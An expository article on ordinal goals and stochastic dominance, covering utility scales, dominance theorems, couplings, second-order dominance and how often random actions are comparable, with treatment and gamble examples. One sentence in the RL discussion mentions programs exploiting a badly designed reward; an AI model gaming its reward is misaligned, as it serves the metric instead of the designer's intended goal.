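# Ordinal and dominance-based measures of goal achievement

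## Goals known only as a ranking of outcomes

An ordinal measure of goal achievement uses only how the possible outcomes rank under a goal. A cardinal measure also uses how much better one outcome is than another. Decision theory, economics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards) mostly use cardinal measures. The usual way to judge an uncertain choice is to assign numbers to its possible outcomes and average them, but for many goals nobody has numbers they would defend.

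Suppose a designer is building a system that recommends treatments. She can rank five outcomes from worst to best: death, decline, no change, partial recovery, full recovery. But she cannot say whether the step from decline to death is twice or ten times as large as the step from partial to full recovery. The system has to choose between two treatments. The first has a 30% chance of decline and a 70% chance of partial recovery. The second has a 40% chance of death and a 60% chance of full recovery. If she numbers the outcomes 0 to 4, both treatments average 2.4. She could change the value of full recovery to 5 or 3.5 without changing her ranking. The first treatment would still average 2.4, but the second would average 3.0 with the higher value and 2.1 with the lower one.

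The probabilities come from a comment by Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations (the attempt at a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), on the LessWrong post *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He used five states, named A to E, and concluded that nobody can decide between two such gambles without first settling how much better E is than D, D than C, and so on. This is plainly right if deciding means comparing averages, but it leaves open what one can do without them.

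### Outcomes, actions and orderings

In the post's general setup, an agent chooses one action from a set, and an outcome follows. An outcome is a complete result that the goal ranks, such as a final state of the world. If the designer cares about the price of a cure, a cheap cure and an expensive one are different outcomes. Actions matter only through the probability they give to each outcome. The setup also includes a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent did not act or took some fixed default action. In the medical case, this might be the course of the disease without treatment. The default distribution plays no role in ranking outcomes, but it provides the starting point for measuring how much an agent achieved.

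The goal is given as a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes by whether one is at least as good as another, but not by how much better it is. The relation "at least as good as" is enough to define "equally good" and "better" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). Outcomes x and y are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and x is better if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. Decision theorists usually also require the ordering to be transitive and complete. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Completeness requires that of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other.

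Completeness is the more doubtful of the two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is questionable whether an agent should be able to compare two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A ranking that may leave such pairs unranked is a partial order. Leaving a pair unranked is different from calling it a tie. If the two outcomes were tied, three new readers would be better than two people reaching sixty, but if they are incomparable, three new readers may be incomparable with that outcome too. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked proof of the standard theorem on utility, accordingly treats completeness as ruling out incomparability but not indifference.

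### What the numbers mean

When there are finitely many outcomes and the ordering is complete and transitive, one can always assign the outcomes numbers that match it. These numbers represent only the order, so any strictly increasing relabelling (one that keeps larger numbers larger) represents it equally well. The designer's 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 could be replaced with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or with 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000.

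In a cardinal utility, the differences between the numbers have meaning as well as their order. It is unique up to scale and zero point, so a utility u can be replaced only by a·u + b, where a is positive. Such changes preserve the ratios between intervals, as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of an agent with utility 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. Doubling all three numbers, or adding 5 to each, changes none of the agent's choices, and the step from vanilla to chocolate remains 60% of the step from no ice cream to vanilla.

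Frank Ramsey proposed a standard method for finding the missing distances in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later took it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she no longer cares which she gets. If she is indifferent when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The method assumes that she judges lotteries by their average utility and can say which odds make her indifferent. The designer in the medical case can't, because she doesn't know what risk of death would make a chance of full recovery exactly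 as good as no change.

### Why the trouble starts at three outcomes

When there are only two outcomes, knowing which is better is enough to rank actions by average utility. An action's average utility is the utility of the worse outcome, plus the probability of the better one times the difference between their utilities. So the action more likely to produce the better outcome ranks first, whatever the two utilities are. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026), a paper on voting, notes the consequence that an agent can prefer x, prefer y or be indifferent between two outcomes x and y, and adding utilities creates no fourth possibility.

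Some numbers that look arbitrary are therefore harmless. A reward common in medical reinforcement learning, which *medR* (2026) uses as a baseline, gives +100 at the end if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. As long as nothing else enters the sum, +1 and 0 would rank every treatment policy the same way. A second baseline in the same paper adds weighted intermediate rewards for the patient's physiological state. There the size of the 100 matters, because it sets how much physiological improvement justifies a given risk of death.

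When there are three possible outcomes instead of two, utilities that order the outcomes the same way can rank actions in opposite orders. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, consider a treatment with three possible results: healthy, unchanged and dead. Suppose the treatment cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while doing nothing leaves everyone unchanged. The two utilities below both rank healthy above unchanged and unchanged above dead.

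| | Dead | Unchanged | Healthy | Average if treated | Average if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First utility | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second utility | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The first utility favours treatment and the second favours leaving the patient alone. More generally, put death at 0, health at 1 and no change at some number m in between. A treatment that cures with probability p and otherwise kills beats doing nothing exactly when p is greater than m. The ordering only places m between 0 and 1, so it doesn't settle the choice for any p strictly between 0 and 1. The value of m also sets an exchange rate between cures and deaths. Treatment is worthwhile when it cures more than m/(1 − m) patients for each one it kills, which is one patient under the first utility and nine under the second. Joppen and Fürnkranz object that numerical rewards force such a rate on the designer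 whether she has thought about it or not. The order healthy, unchanged, dead contains no rate, so a rule for deciding whether to treat must either add one or leave the choice open.

In a platform game where a character can jump a deadly gap or stand still, a search program that averages the scores of simulated games often stands still, because a few deaths pull the average for jumping below the modest, steady score for waiting. Researchers have called this behaviour cowardly. That complaint is fair in a game, but it depends on how bad losing a life is compared with getting stuck, which a ranking of game states does not specify. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also makes a practical case for asking designers only for a ranking, because a mistaken order is easier to repair than mistaken numbers when a program exploits a badly designed reward.

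The same problem arises where no chance is involved. Developers of language models commonly collect judgements of the form "response A is better than response B" and train on those. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always select the model its developer would most prefer, however many comparisons it gets. In their example, one model is better on two prompts out of three, by 0.2 each, and the other is better on the third because it removes a dangerous medical error, a gain worth 100. The comparisons show only that the first model won twice and the second won once. Adding up value across prompts requires knowing how much better one response is than another, just as averaging over chance outcomes does in the treatment case.

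Standard methods assume that the size of an improvement can be inferred from how often people would choose it. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose a text without a spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, though the two improvements differ greatly in size. They instead ask labellers how much money they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took roughly 6 to 10% more time per item, and a model trained on them predicted held-out amounts with an error about 56% lower than one trained on bare comparisons. So labellers can sometimes report distances between outcomes, and their answers are not just noise. However, the labellers never paid these amounts, and the method assumes that every dollar is worth the same. Asking for dollar amounts is also unlikely to help someone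 who cannot compare death with disability.

### Three tasks and one test

Much confusion about ordinal goals comes from failing to separate three tasks: ranking certain outcomes, ranking uncertain actions, and scoring how well an agent served the goal. An ordering is enough for the first task, except where it leaves outcomes unranked. The treatment example shows that it may not be enough for the second. The third can be hard even when no uncertainty is left, because knowing that an agent reached the second-best of three outcomes tells us little about how much it achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* appeals to the intuition that second place should count for more when it is almost as good as first and far better than third. An ordinal score can't reflect this, since the order is the same whatever the gaps between outcomes. It can use probabilities, such as how likely the default distribution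 was to produce a result at least as good as the one achieved. Optimization power, a score in bits, works this way. These probabilities come from beliefs about the world, so the goal is still only an ordering.

The test for all such measures goes back to the psychology of measurement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the changes of numbering they allow. Length, for example, can be given in inches or centimetres. An ordinal scale allows any strictly increasing change, while an interval scale (the kind a cardinal utility has) allows only linear ones. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) reports the rule he drew from this, which is to use only statistics that stay the same under every allowed change. For goals known only as a ranking of outcomes, this means that a measure that ranks one action above another must still do so after every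 strictly increasing relabelling of the outcomes. Average utility fails this test, as the designer's two treatments showed.

A measure that never ranks any actions would pass the relabelling test, so one should also check how many pairs of actions a measure ranks. A rule could pass and still rank or tie every pair by replacing the numbers it receives with each outcome's rank and averaging those ranks. Relabelling the outcomes with new numbers in the same order wouldn't change its results, but averaging ranks treats every step in the ranking as equally large, and the designer never specified those distances. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a post from a 2024 research camp on AI safety, calls numbering by rank an "unjustified hack". Passing the relabelling test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a purely ordinal verdict, and when a measure ranks many pairs, one should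 check what assumptions those rankings depend on.

### Optimization without a utility function

Writers on agent foundations want ordinal measures so that they can describe goal-directed behaviour in systems that have no preferences in any ordinary sense. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair imagines probes that land all over a cratered planet and roll to the bottoms of the craters. He says optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering over time, and in this example the ordering is "lower is better". He calls this ordering "emphatically not a utility function", but he requires it to be complete, because if two states were incomparable, we couldn't tell whether a move from one to the other was progress. The research group Dovetail treats agents as a special kind of optimization process. In *Order-theoretic optimization*, it defends starting from an ordering because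 a theorem that assumes less about a system is more likely to hold for real systems.

According to Altair, agents need a utility function as well as a ranking of outcomes, because they have to choose among actions whose results they know are uncertain. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by small downhill steps, only has to find which way is down. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that something like a utility function might fit even a ball rolling down a hill, with weights that reflect how often it gets stuck in large, medium or small holes. Altair agreed that anyone can attach increasing numbers to an ordering, but said he had never needed to put weights on it when studying optimization.

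*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that because most real environments are uncertain, comparing two optimizers usually means comparing probabilities of better and worse states, which requires assigning real numbers to the states. If so, the ordinal notion is of little use outside deterministic toy systems. The argument is right about pairs like the designer's two treatments, but not about every pair. If one treatment brings partial recovery with probability 70% and decline with probability 30%, and another brings the same two results with probabilities 60% and 40%, the first has the higher average on every set of numbers that respects the order. Stochastic dominance is the general condition under which this happens.

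## Stochastic dominance between uncertain actions

Suppose two actions, p and q, can each lead to four outcomes, numbered 1 to 4 from worst to best. Action p yields them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and action q with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Comparing these probabilities one outcome at a time doesn't help much, because a difference at one outcome can be good or bad. For example, p makes outcome 2 less likely than q does, which is good if the difference goes to better outcomes and bad if it goes to outcome 1. Tail probabilities remove this ambiguity. An action's tail probability at an outcome is the probability that the action yields a result at least as good as that outcome.

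| Probability of at least | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action p | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Action q | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An uncertain action p has first-order stochastic dominance over another, q, if p is at least as likely as q to reach the pass mark, wherever it is set. Let the outcomes be x1, …, xn from worst to best, let p give them probabilities p1, …, pn, and write P(k) = pk + … + pn for the probability that p yields xk or better. Define Q(k) for q in the same way. Then p dominates q if P(k) ≥ Q(k) for every k. P(1) and Q(1) both equal 1, so checking dominance takes n − 1 comparisons. With two outcomes, there is only one comparison to make, which is why their exact utilities don't matter.

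Many texts use the probability of doing no better than a given outcome, which reverses the inequality. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, in which the dominating action is no more likely than the other to give a result at or below any given level. Neither version uses numbers attached to outcomes, so dominance passes the relabelling test.

Statisticians and economists took up stochastic dominance for different reasons. Lehmann (1955), in *Ordered Families of Distributions*, compared several ways to formalize the intuition that larger values of a parameter go with larger values of the random variable, and applied them to statistical tests. Economists wanted to compare risky prospects without knowing the chooser's utilities. The usual early references are Quirk and Saposnik (1962), *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions*, and Hadar and Russell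 (1969), *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*. In *Stochastic dominance and diversification* (1971), Hadar and Russell described their theorems connecting dominance with preference as the foundation for applying dominance to behaviour under uncertainty. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces some forms of the idea back to 1932 but dates its wide use to 1969–1970.

### Agreement among all utilities

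The central theorem connects tail probabilities with expected utility. A utility respects the ordering if it never assigns a better outcome a lower number, so that u1 ≤ u2 ≤ … ≤ un. For finitely many fully ranked outcomes, p dominates q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every utility that respects the ordering.

To prove that dominance implies agreement, think of each outcome's utility as a climb from the worst outcome. The utility of x3, for example, is u1 plus the step from u1 to u2 plus the step from u2 to u3. An action gains the step from u2 to u3 whenever it yields x3 or anything better, which happens with probability P(3). Adding up all the steps, each weighted by the probability of gaining it, gives the expected utility of p:

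E(p) = u1 + (u2 − u1)·P(2) + (u3 − u2)·P(3) + … + (un − un−1)·P(n).

Mathematicians call this rearrangement summation by parts. Subtracting the same expression for q leaves

E(p) − E(q) = (u2 − u1)·[P(2) − Q(2)] + … + (un − un−1)·[P(n) − Q(n)].

No step is negative, because the utility respects the ordering. If p dominates q, no bracket is negative either. So the sum cannot be negative, and p has at least as high an expected utility as q.

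In the four-outcome example, the brackets are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the expected utilities are 2.0 for p and 1.5 for q. Raising the utility of the best outcome from 3 to 10 changes them to 4.8 and 2.9. p's lead grows from 0.5 to 1.9, but no choice of steps could make it negative.

For the other direction, suppose p has at least as high an expected utility as q under every utility that respects the ordering. For any outcome xj, the utility that gives 1 to xj and everything better, and 0 to everything worse, respects the ordering. Its expected value is the probability of getting xj or something better, which is P(j) for p and Q(j) for q, so P(j) ≥ Q(j). This holds for every outcome from x2 to xn, so p dominates q.

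The theorem also holds for utilities that give every better outcome a strictly higher value. The step utilities don't do this, since they treat a pass and a brilliant pass as equally good even when the ordering ranks one above the other. Suppose P(j) is less than Q(j) by d. To make the utilities strict, we can add a small bonus ε > 0 to the step utility for each place an outcome stands above the worst. The bonuses change the difference in expected utility by at most ε·(n − 1), so q still has the higher expected utility if ε is less than d/(n − 1). Under strict utilities, an action that dominates a different action has a strictly higher expected utility, because every step is positive and at least one bracket is positive.

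The step utilities are enough for the proof because any increasing utility on a fully ranked finite set is a sum of step functions with non-negative weights, plus a constant that affects no comparison. Sargent and Stachurski (2024) set this result as an exercise in their graduate textbook *Dynamic Programming*. A person's cardinal utility therefore amounts to a set of weights on pass marks. If one action does at least as well as another at every pass mark, its expected utility is at least as high whatever the weights are.

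### The verdicts an ordering supports

Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility, but an observer knows only how she ranks outcomes. Any utility function that matches the ranking could be hers. The observer can be sure that she likes p at least as much as q only if p has at least as high an expected utility as q under every such function. By the theorem, this holds exactly when p dominates q. Sargent and Stachurski likewise describe dominance as unanimity among all expected-utility maximizers who prefer more to less.

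The ordering alone can't rank two actions, p and q, when neither dominates the other. In that case, p is more likely to produce an outcome at least as good as some outcome x, and q is more likely to produce one at least as good as some other outcome y. A utility that rises almost entirely at x favours p, and one that rises almost entirely at y favours q. Both utilities fit everything the observer knows, so the observer has no basis for ruling out either one.

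Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2026), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, use this fact to study planners who distribute objects by lottery. Their planner knows how each person ranks the objects but not how strong those preferences are. They note that one lottery dominates another exactly when every utility consistent with the ranking gives it a higher value, and that two lotteries are incomparable exactly when two consistent utilities rank them in opposite ways. The planner may also allow for people who don't maximize expected utility. As long as such people never prefer a dominated lottery, including them adds no disagreement about pairs that dominance ranks, so the planner can still safely make the same comparisons.

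However, excluding some utilities can make more verdicts safe. In the earlier example of a treatment that cures 80% of patients and kills the rest, the tails cross. If we knew that remaining in the same condition was worth more than 0.8 on a scale from death (0) to health (1), doing nothing would be the better choice, but the ranking doesn't contain that information.

### Drawing both actions together

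A third equivalent form of dominance replaces tails and utilities with a coupling, which is a joint draw of both actions' outcomes from a single source of chance. Action p dominates q if and only if some coupling makes p's outcome never worse than q's.

We can build one for the four-outcome example by drawing a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and using the same number to select each action's outcome. For each action, we assign the outcomes, from worst to best, to successive intervals between 0 and 1, each as long as its outcome's probability.

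| Random number | Outcome of p | Outcome of q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 4 | 4 |

Each action keeps its original probabilities. For example, action q yields outcome 2 when the number is between 0.2 and 0.5, which happens 30% of the time. Action p's outcome is one place better than q's half the time and the same as q's the other half.

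The construction works whenever p dominates q. Action p falls below outcome xj only when the random number is less than 1 − P(j), and q falls below it when the number is less than 1 − Q(j). Since P(j) is at least Q(j), q falls below xj whenever p does. Conversely, if some joint draw never leaves p worse off than q, then p reaches xj whenever q does, so p's tail probability is at least as high as q's.

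A coupling can make dominance obvious without computing the tails of both distributions, which is tedious. Sargent and Stachurski compare the number of heads in 10 tosses of a fair coin with the number in 18. One can let the two counts share their first 10 tosses, so the longer series can never contain fewer heads.

The general result, which also covers partially ordered outcomes, is usually called Strassen's theorem. *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) calls the name formally misleading, because Strassen mentioned the result only briefly, as a possible application of another theorem, and never wrote out the dominance condition. *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024) states that the coupling, the condition on probabilities and the condition on increasing functions are equivalent. *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) points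 out that the shared random number gives an easy proof when the outcomes are fully ranked, but that partial orders need a harder proof even with finitely many outcomes.

A coupling shows that the two actions could be linked so that p never does worse, not that they actually are. If their outcomes are independent, q yields the better outcome 24% of the time. Arnold and colleagues give a more extreme example. One prospect pays 0 or 2/3 with equal probability, and another pays 1/3 or 1 with equal probability. The second dominates, and it always pays more if the two low payments occur together and the two high payments occur together. But if each prospect's low payment coincides with the other's high payment, the first prospect pays more half the time.

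### Dominance state by state

Statewise dominance, unlike stochastic dominance, depends on how the actions' results are linked. It applies when one can list the possible states of the world and say what each action yields in each of them. One action dominates another statewise if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney treats stochastic dominance as a generalization of this relation and illustrates the difference with two tickets on the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and both otherwise pay nothing. The Tails ticket dominates stochastically, because it is equally likely to pay at least $1 and more likely to pay $2, but it doesn't dominate statewise, because it pays less if the coin lands heads.

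Statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance, because the actual states provide a coupling in which the dominant action never does worse. Conversely, if one action stochastically dominates another, a coupling replaces the actual states with imaginary ones in which the dominant action does at least as well in every state. In *A Note on First Degree Stochastic Dominance*, Hansen, Holt and Peled (1978) established this kind of link between stochastic dominance and what they called pointwise dominance.

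This gives a reason to respect dominance that doesn't rely on expected utility. We can replace the two tickets with a pair that has the same prizes and probabilities, but where both tickets win on tails. Anyone who cares about money would then choose the $2 ticket over the $1 ticket. If only the probabilities of outcomes matter, they should also choose the $2 ticket from the original pair.

If someone would regret holding the Tails ticket when the coin landed heads, then "no money" and "no money, after turning down the winning ticket" are different outcomes for her. Her ranking should list them separately, so her regret is not a reason to reject that last premise. Tarsney calls the rule against choosing dominated options almost entirely uncontroversial, and he knows of no widely discussed normative decision theory that violates it. He also defends the much bolder claim that rationality requires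 nothing else.

In practice, the tail probabilities usually have to be estimated from data. Arnold and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis that an old treatment dominates a new one by betting against it. At a chosen pass mark, a bettor doubles her stake if only the new treatment's result exceeds the mark, loses it if only the old treatment's result does, and gets it back otherwise. If the old treatment dominates, no such bet makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she keeps betting. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the new treatment exceeds some mark more often than the old one. The bets use only whether results exceed a mark, so they suit outcomes that have a ranking but no scale. However, a large fortune is evidence only that the old treatment does not dominate, and the two may still be incomparable. Showing that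 the new treatment dominates is a separate problem, which the paper sketches and solves only under further conditions.

### When the tails cross

The designer's two treatments come from Altair's case, in which A is the worst of five states and E is the best. One gamble gives B (30%) or D (70%), and the other gives A (40%) or E (60%).

| Probability of at least | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
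| B-or-D gamble | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A-or-E gamble | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The B-or-D gamble is more likely to reach at least B, at least C and at least D, but only the A-or-E gamble can reach E. The tails cross, so neither gamble dominates, and by the theorem there must be utilities that rank the gambles in opposite orders. If E is far better than the other outcomes, as with utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 for A to E, the A-or-E gamble has the higher expected utility, at 6 against 2.4. If A is far worse than the others, as with utilities of 0, 3, 3.3, 3.6 and 4, the B-or-D gamble has the higher expected utility, at 3.42 against 2.4.

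Summation by parts shows exactly which distances matter. Writing A, B, D and E for the utilities of those states, the lead of the B-or-D gamble is

0.4·(B − A) + 0.1·(D − B) − 0.6·(E − D).

State C drops out because neither gamble can produce it. With equal spacing, the three terms are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6. They sum to zero, so the gambles tie, as they did when the designer numbered her outcomes 0 to 4.

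The agent can choose the B-or-D gamble without exact utilities if she knows that the step from D to E is less than two thirds as large as the step from A to B, because the first term then outweighs the last. So Altair slightly overstates the requirement when he says, in his comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, that she must first put numbers on these distances. But he is right that the ordering alone isn't enough here, because she still has to compare distances.

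Someone replying to Altair asked why the agent has to choose between the two distributions when it could average them and sample from the result. This would produce an action, but under every utility, the expected utility of a fair toss between the gambles is halfway between theirs. So unless the two gambles tie, one of them is better than the toss, and the ordering still doesn't determine which. The toss is also incomparable with both gambles, because it reaches B with probability 0.8 and E with probability 0.3.

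### Second-order dominance

Economists often rank more pairs of actions by considering fewer utilities. When outcomes are amounts of money, they may assume that the chooser is risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before. One action second-order dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every increasing utility of this kind. This is a weaker requirement than first-order dominance, which covers all increasing utilities, whether risk-averse or not.

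To check it, we find the probability that an action yields each amount or less, then add up these probabilities from the lowest amount. The dominating action's running total must never be higher than the other's. If the states A to E are worth $0, $1, $2, $3 and $4, the totals for Altair's gambles are as follows.

| Running total up to | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-or-D gamble | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
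| A-or-E gamble | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The B-or-D gamble never has the higher total, so it second-order dominates the other gamble, and every risk-averse chooser likes it at least as much. If E is instead worth $10, the ranking of the states is unchanged, but by the top of the scale the B-or-D gamble's total reaches 7.6 and the other gamble's reaches 4. The B-or-D gamble no longer dominates, so second-order dominance fails the relabelling test.

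Second-order stochastic dominance fails when outcomes are only ranked, because its running totals depend on how far apart the outcomes lie. Dollars provide that spacing for money, so it makes sense to assume further that the chooser is risk averse. For outcomes such as death, decline and partial recovery, the assumption that "each step is worth no more than the last" has no meaning until someone specifies which steps are the same size.

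Second-order dominance ranks more pairs of actions than first-order dominance, but the extra rankings disappear if they must hold under every relabelling that preserves the order of the outcomes. Second-order dominance requires at least as high an average label, because a chooser who values every unit equally counts as risk-averse. Any utility that ranks the outcomes correctly could serve as the labels. An action that second-order dominates another under all labellings must therefore have at least as high an average under every such utility, which is the definition of first-order dominance.

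## How many pairs of actions stochastic dominance can rank

Stochastic dominance leaves two actions unranked when their tail probabilities cross. How often this happens depends on the actions, but it can be calculated exactly for actions picked at random. Fried (2020), in *On the restrictiveness of the hazard rate order*, considers two actions whose probability distributions are drawn independently and uniformly from all distributions over n outcomes. The chance that a given one of them dominates the other is 1/n, a result Fried takes from an earlier paper.

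Fried's "n-simplex" is a list of n probabilities, so n is the number of outcomes, although an n-dimensional simplex usually has n + 1 corners. With this reading, the formula gives the right answer for two outcomes, where each action has a 1/2 chance of dominating the other and every pair is comparable. Because either action can dominate the other, two random actions over n outcomes are comparable with probability 2/n, which is 67% for 3 outcomes, 20% for 10 and 2% for 100.

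### Why the chance is 2/m

Subtracting q's probability from p's for each outcome gives m differences, which sum to zero because each action's probabilities sum to 1. If we add up the differences from the best outcome down, each running total is p's tail probability minus q's. So p dominates q if no running total is negative.

Now we write the m differences around a circle. Going round once brings the running total back to where it began, and with probability one the total has a single lowest point. If we start counting just after that point, every running total before the last is positive. If we start anywhere else, the total is negative when we reach the lowest point. So exactly one of the m starting points keeps the total positive until the last step.

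In the earlier four-outcome example, the differences from the best outcome down are 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, with running totals of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Starting from the second difference and adding the first one last gives running totals of 0, −0.1, −0.2 and 0, which fails because two of them are negative. The other two starting points fail at the first step because they begin with −0.1.

Uniform draws treat all outcomes alike, so every rotation of a list of differences is equally likely. The starting point that works is therefore the best outcome with probability 1/m. By the same reasoning, q dominates p with probability 1/m, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2/m.

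The proof needs only a continuous random procedure that treats all outcomes alike, so the draws don't have to be uniform. Real actions rarely fit this assumption. A better-made version of a drug may move probability from each outcome to the next better one, and then it dominates however many outcomes there are. Arnold and colleagues use the case of two normal distributions (bell curves), where one dominates the other only if their spreads are equal. Any two with equal spreads can be compared, even though they have infinitely many possible outcomes. Real shortlists can also be harder to rank than random ones, because someone may already have discarded the dominated options. So 2/m is a useful baseline, but not an estimate of how often dominance will settle an actual decision.

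### Stricter orders

Statisticians also use two stricter orders. The hazard-rate order ranks p above q if the ratio of their tail probabilities, P(k)/Q(k), never falls as k moves to better outcomes. If so, p still dominates q after we learn that the result reached any given level. The likelihood-ratio order applies the same condition to the probabilities of single outcomes, and p then still dominates q after we learn that the result lies in any given set. For two random actions with n possible outcomes, Fried gives the chance that p ranks above q as 1/2^(n−1) under the hazard-rate order and 1/n! under the likelihood-ratio order. The chance that the two actions are comparable in either direction is twice as large.

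| Number of outcomes | Stochastic dominance | Hazard-rate order | Likelihood-ratio order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 40% | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.4% | 0.00006% |

All three orders pass the relabelling test because none uses distances between outcomes. But the stricter two leave some pairs of actions unranked even though the ordering of outcomes is enough to rank them. If one action stochastically dominates another, its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that respects the ordering, so someone choosing between fixed actions has no reason to require a stricter order.

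### Merging outcomes into grades

Distinguishing fewer outcomes can let stochastic dominance rank more pairs of actions. Merging neighbouring outcomes into one grade removes the pass marks between them and leaves the other pass marks unchanged. An action that dominated another before the merger therefore still does, and a crossing disappears if it depended on a removed mark.

One of the designer's two treatments leads to decline (30%) or partial recovery (70%), and the other leads to death (40%) or full recovery (60%). If she merges partial and full recovery into "recovered", the first treatment dominates, because it is more likely to avoid death (100% against 60%) and more likely to bring recovery (70% against 60%). If she instead merges every outcome short of full recovery, the second treatment dominates, because it has a 60% chance of full recovery and the first has none. Her ranking of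 the five outcomes is the same in both cases, but which treatment dominates depends on which outcomes she merges.

Merging two outcomes sets the utility difference between them to zero. A verdict reached this way holds for every utility function that ignores the difference between merged outcomes, but the original ordering gives no reason to ignore it. Someone who doesn't care whether a recovery is partial or full can safely merge the two, but she should have ranked them as equally good in the first place.

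Grouping outcomes into grades can make many more pairs of actions comparable. If we sort 100 interchangeable outcomes into ten grades of ten neighbouring outcomes each, the circle argument applies to the grades, and the chance that two random actions are comparable rises from 2% to 20%.

### Dominance as a complete theory of choice

One could also accept that many pairs have no ranking. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no available option stochastically dominates it. The "only if" part is the familiar requirement not to choose dominated options. He supports it by asking how anyone could argue for a dominated option, since the dominating option always offers at least as high a chance of an outcome at least as good. In the paper's later text, he acknowledges challenges to the requirement for gambles without finite expectations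 and for incomparable outcomes, but finds them unpersuasive.

The "if" part is radical, and Tarsney knows of only one earlier advocate, Charles Manski. Dissatisfaction with expected value motivates his view. An agent who maximizes the expected number of lives saved must give up a near-certain good for a 1 in 10^30 chance of a payoff, if that payoff is large enough. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms avoid this only because they require very little. They let her maximize the expectation of any increasing function of lives saved, so they don't even require her to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10.

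Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the first option higher either, because the second is more likely to save at least 10 people. In a single choice between two options, Tarsney's theory permits whatever some expected-utility maximizer with the same ranking of outcomes would choose. It is more permissive over several choices, because the agent may treat full recovery as immensely better than partial recovery in one decision and as barely better in the next.

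Stochastic dominance can also rank options in some cases where expected value cannot, such as when a theory of value only ranks outcomes or when payoffs are infinite. If two options each have some chance of an infinite good, expected value treats them as equal, even when one chance is much larger. Stochastic dominance ranks the option with the larger chance higher if the options are otherwise alike.

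### Background uncertainty

Tarsney responds to the charge that stochastic dominance is too permissive by arguing that it ranks more of the options real agents face than simple examples suggest. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. Neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to save two lives and doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death.

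Now suppose the agent cares about the total value of the world, which is the result of her action plus a background value she is unsure of. For any threshold x, the gamble lifts the total to at least x if it succeeds and the background is up to two units below x. It drops the total below x if it fails and the background is at x or less than one unit above it. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching x if the background is more likely to fall in the two-unit interval below x than in the one-unit interval above it. If this holds at every x, the gamble dominates.

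It does hold if the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of two within three units. The lower interval is twice as wide, which makes up for a density up to twice as high in the upper one.

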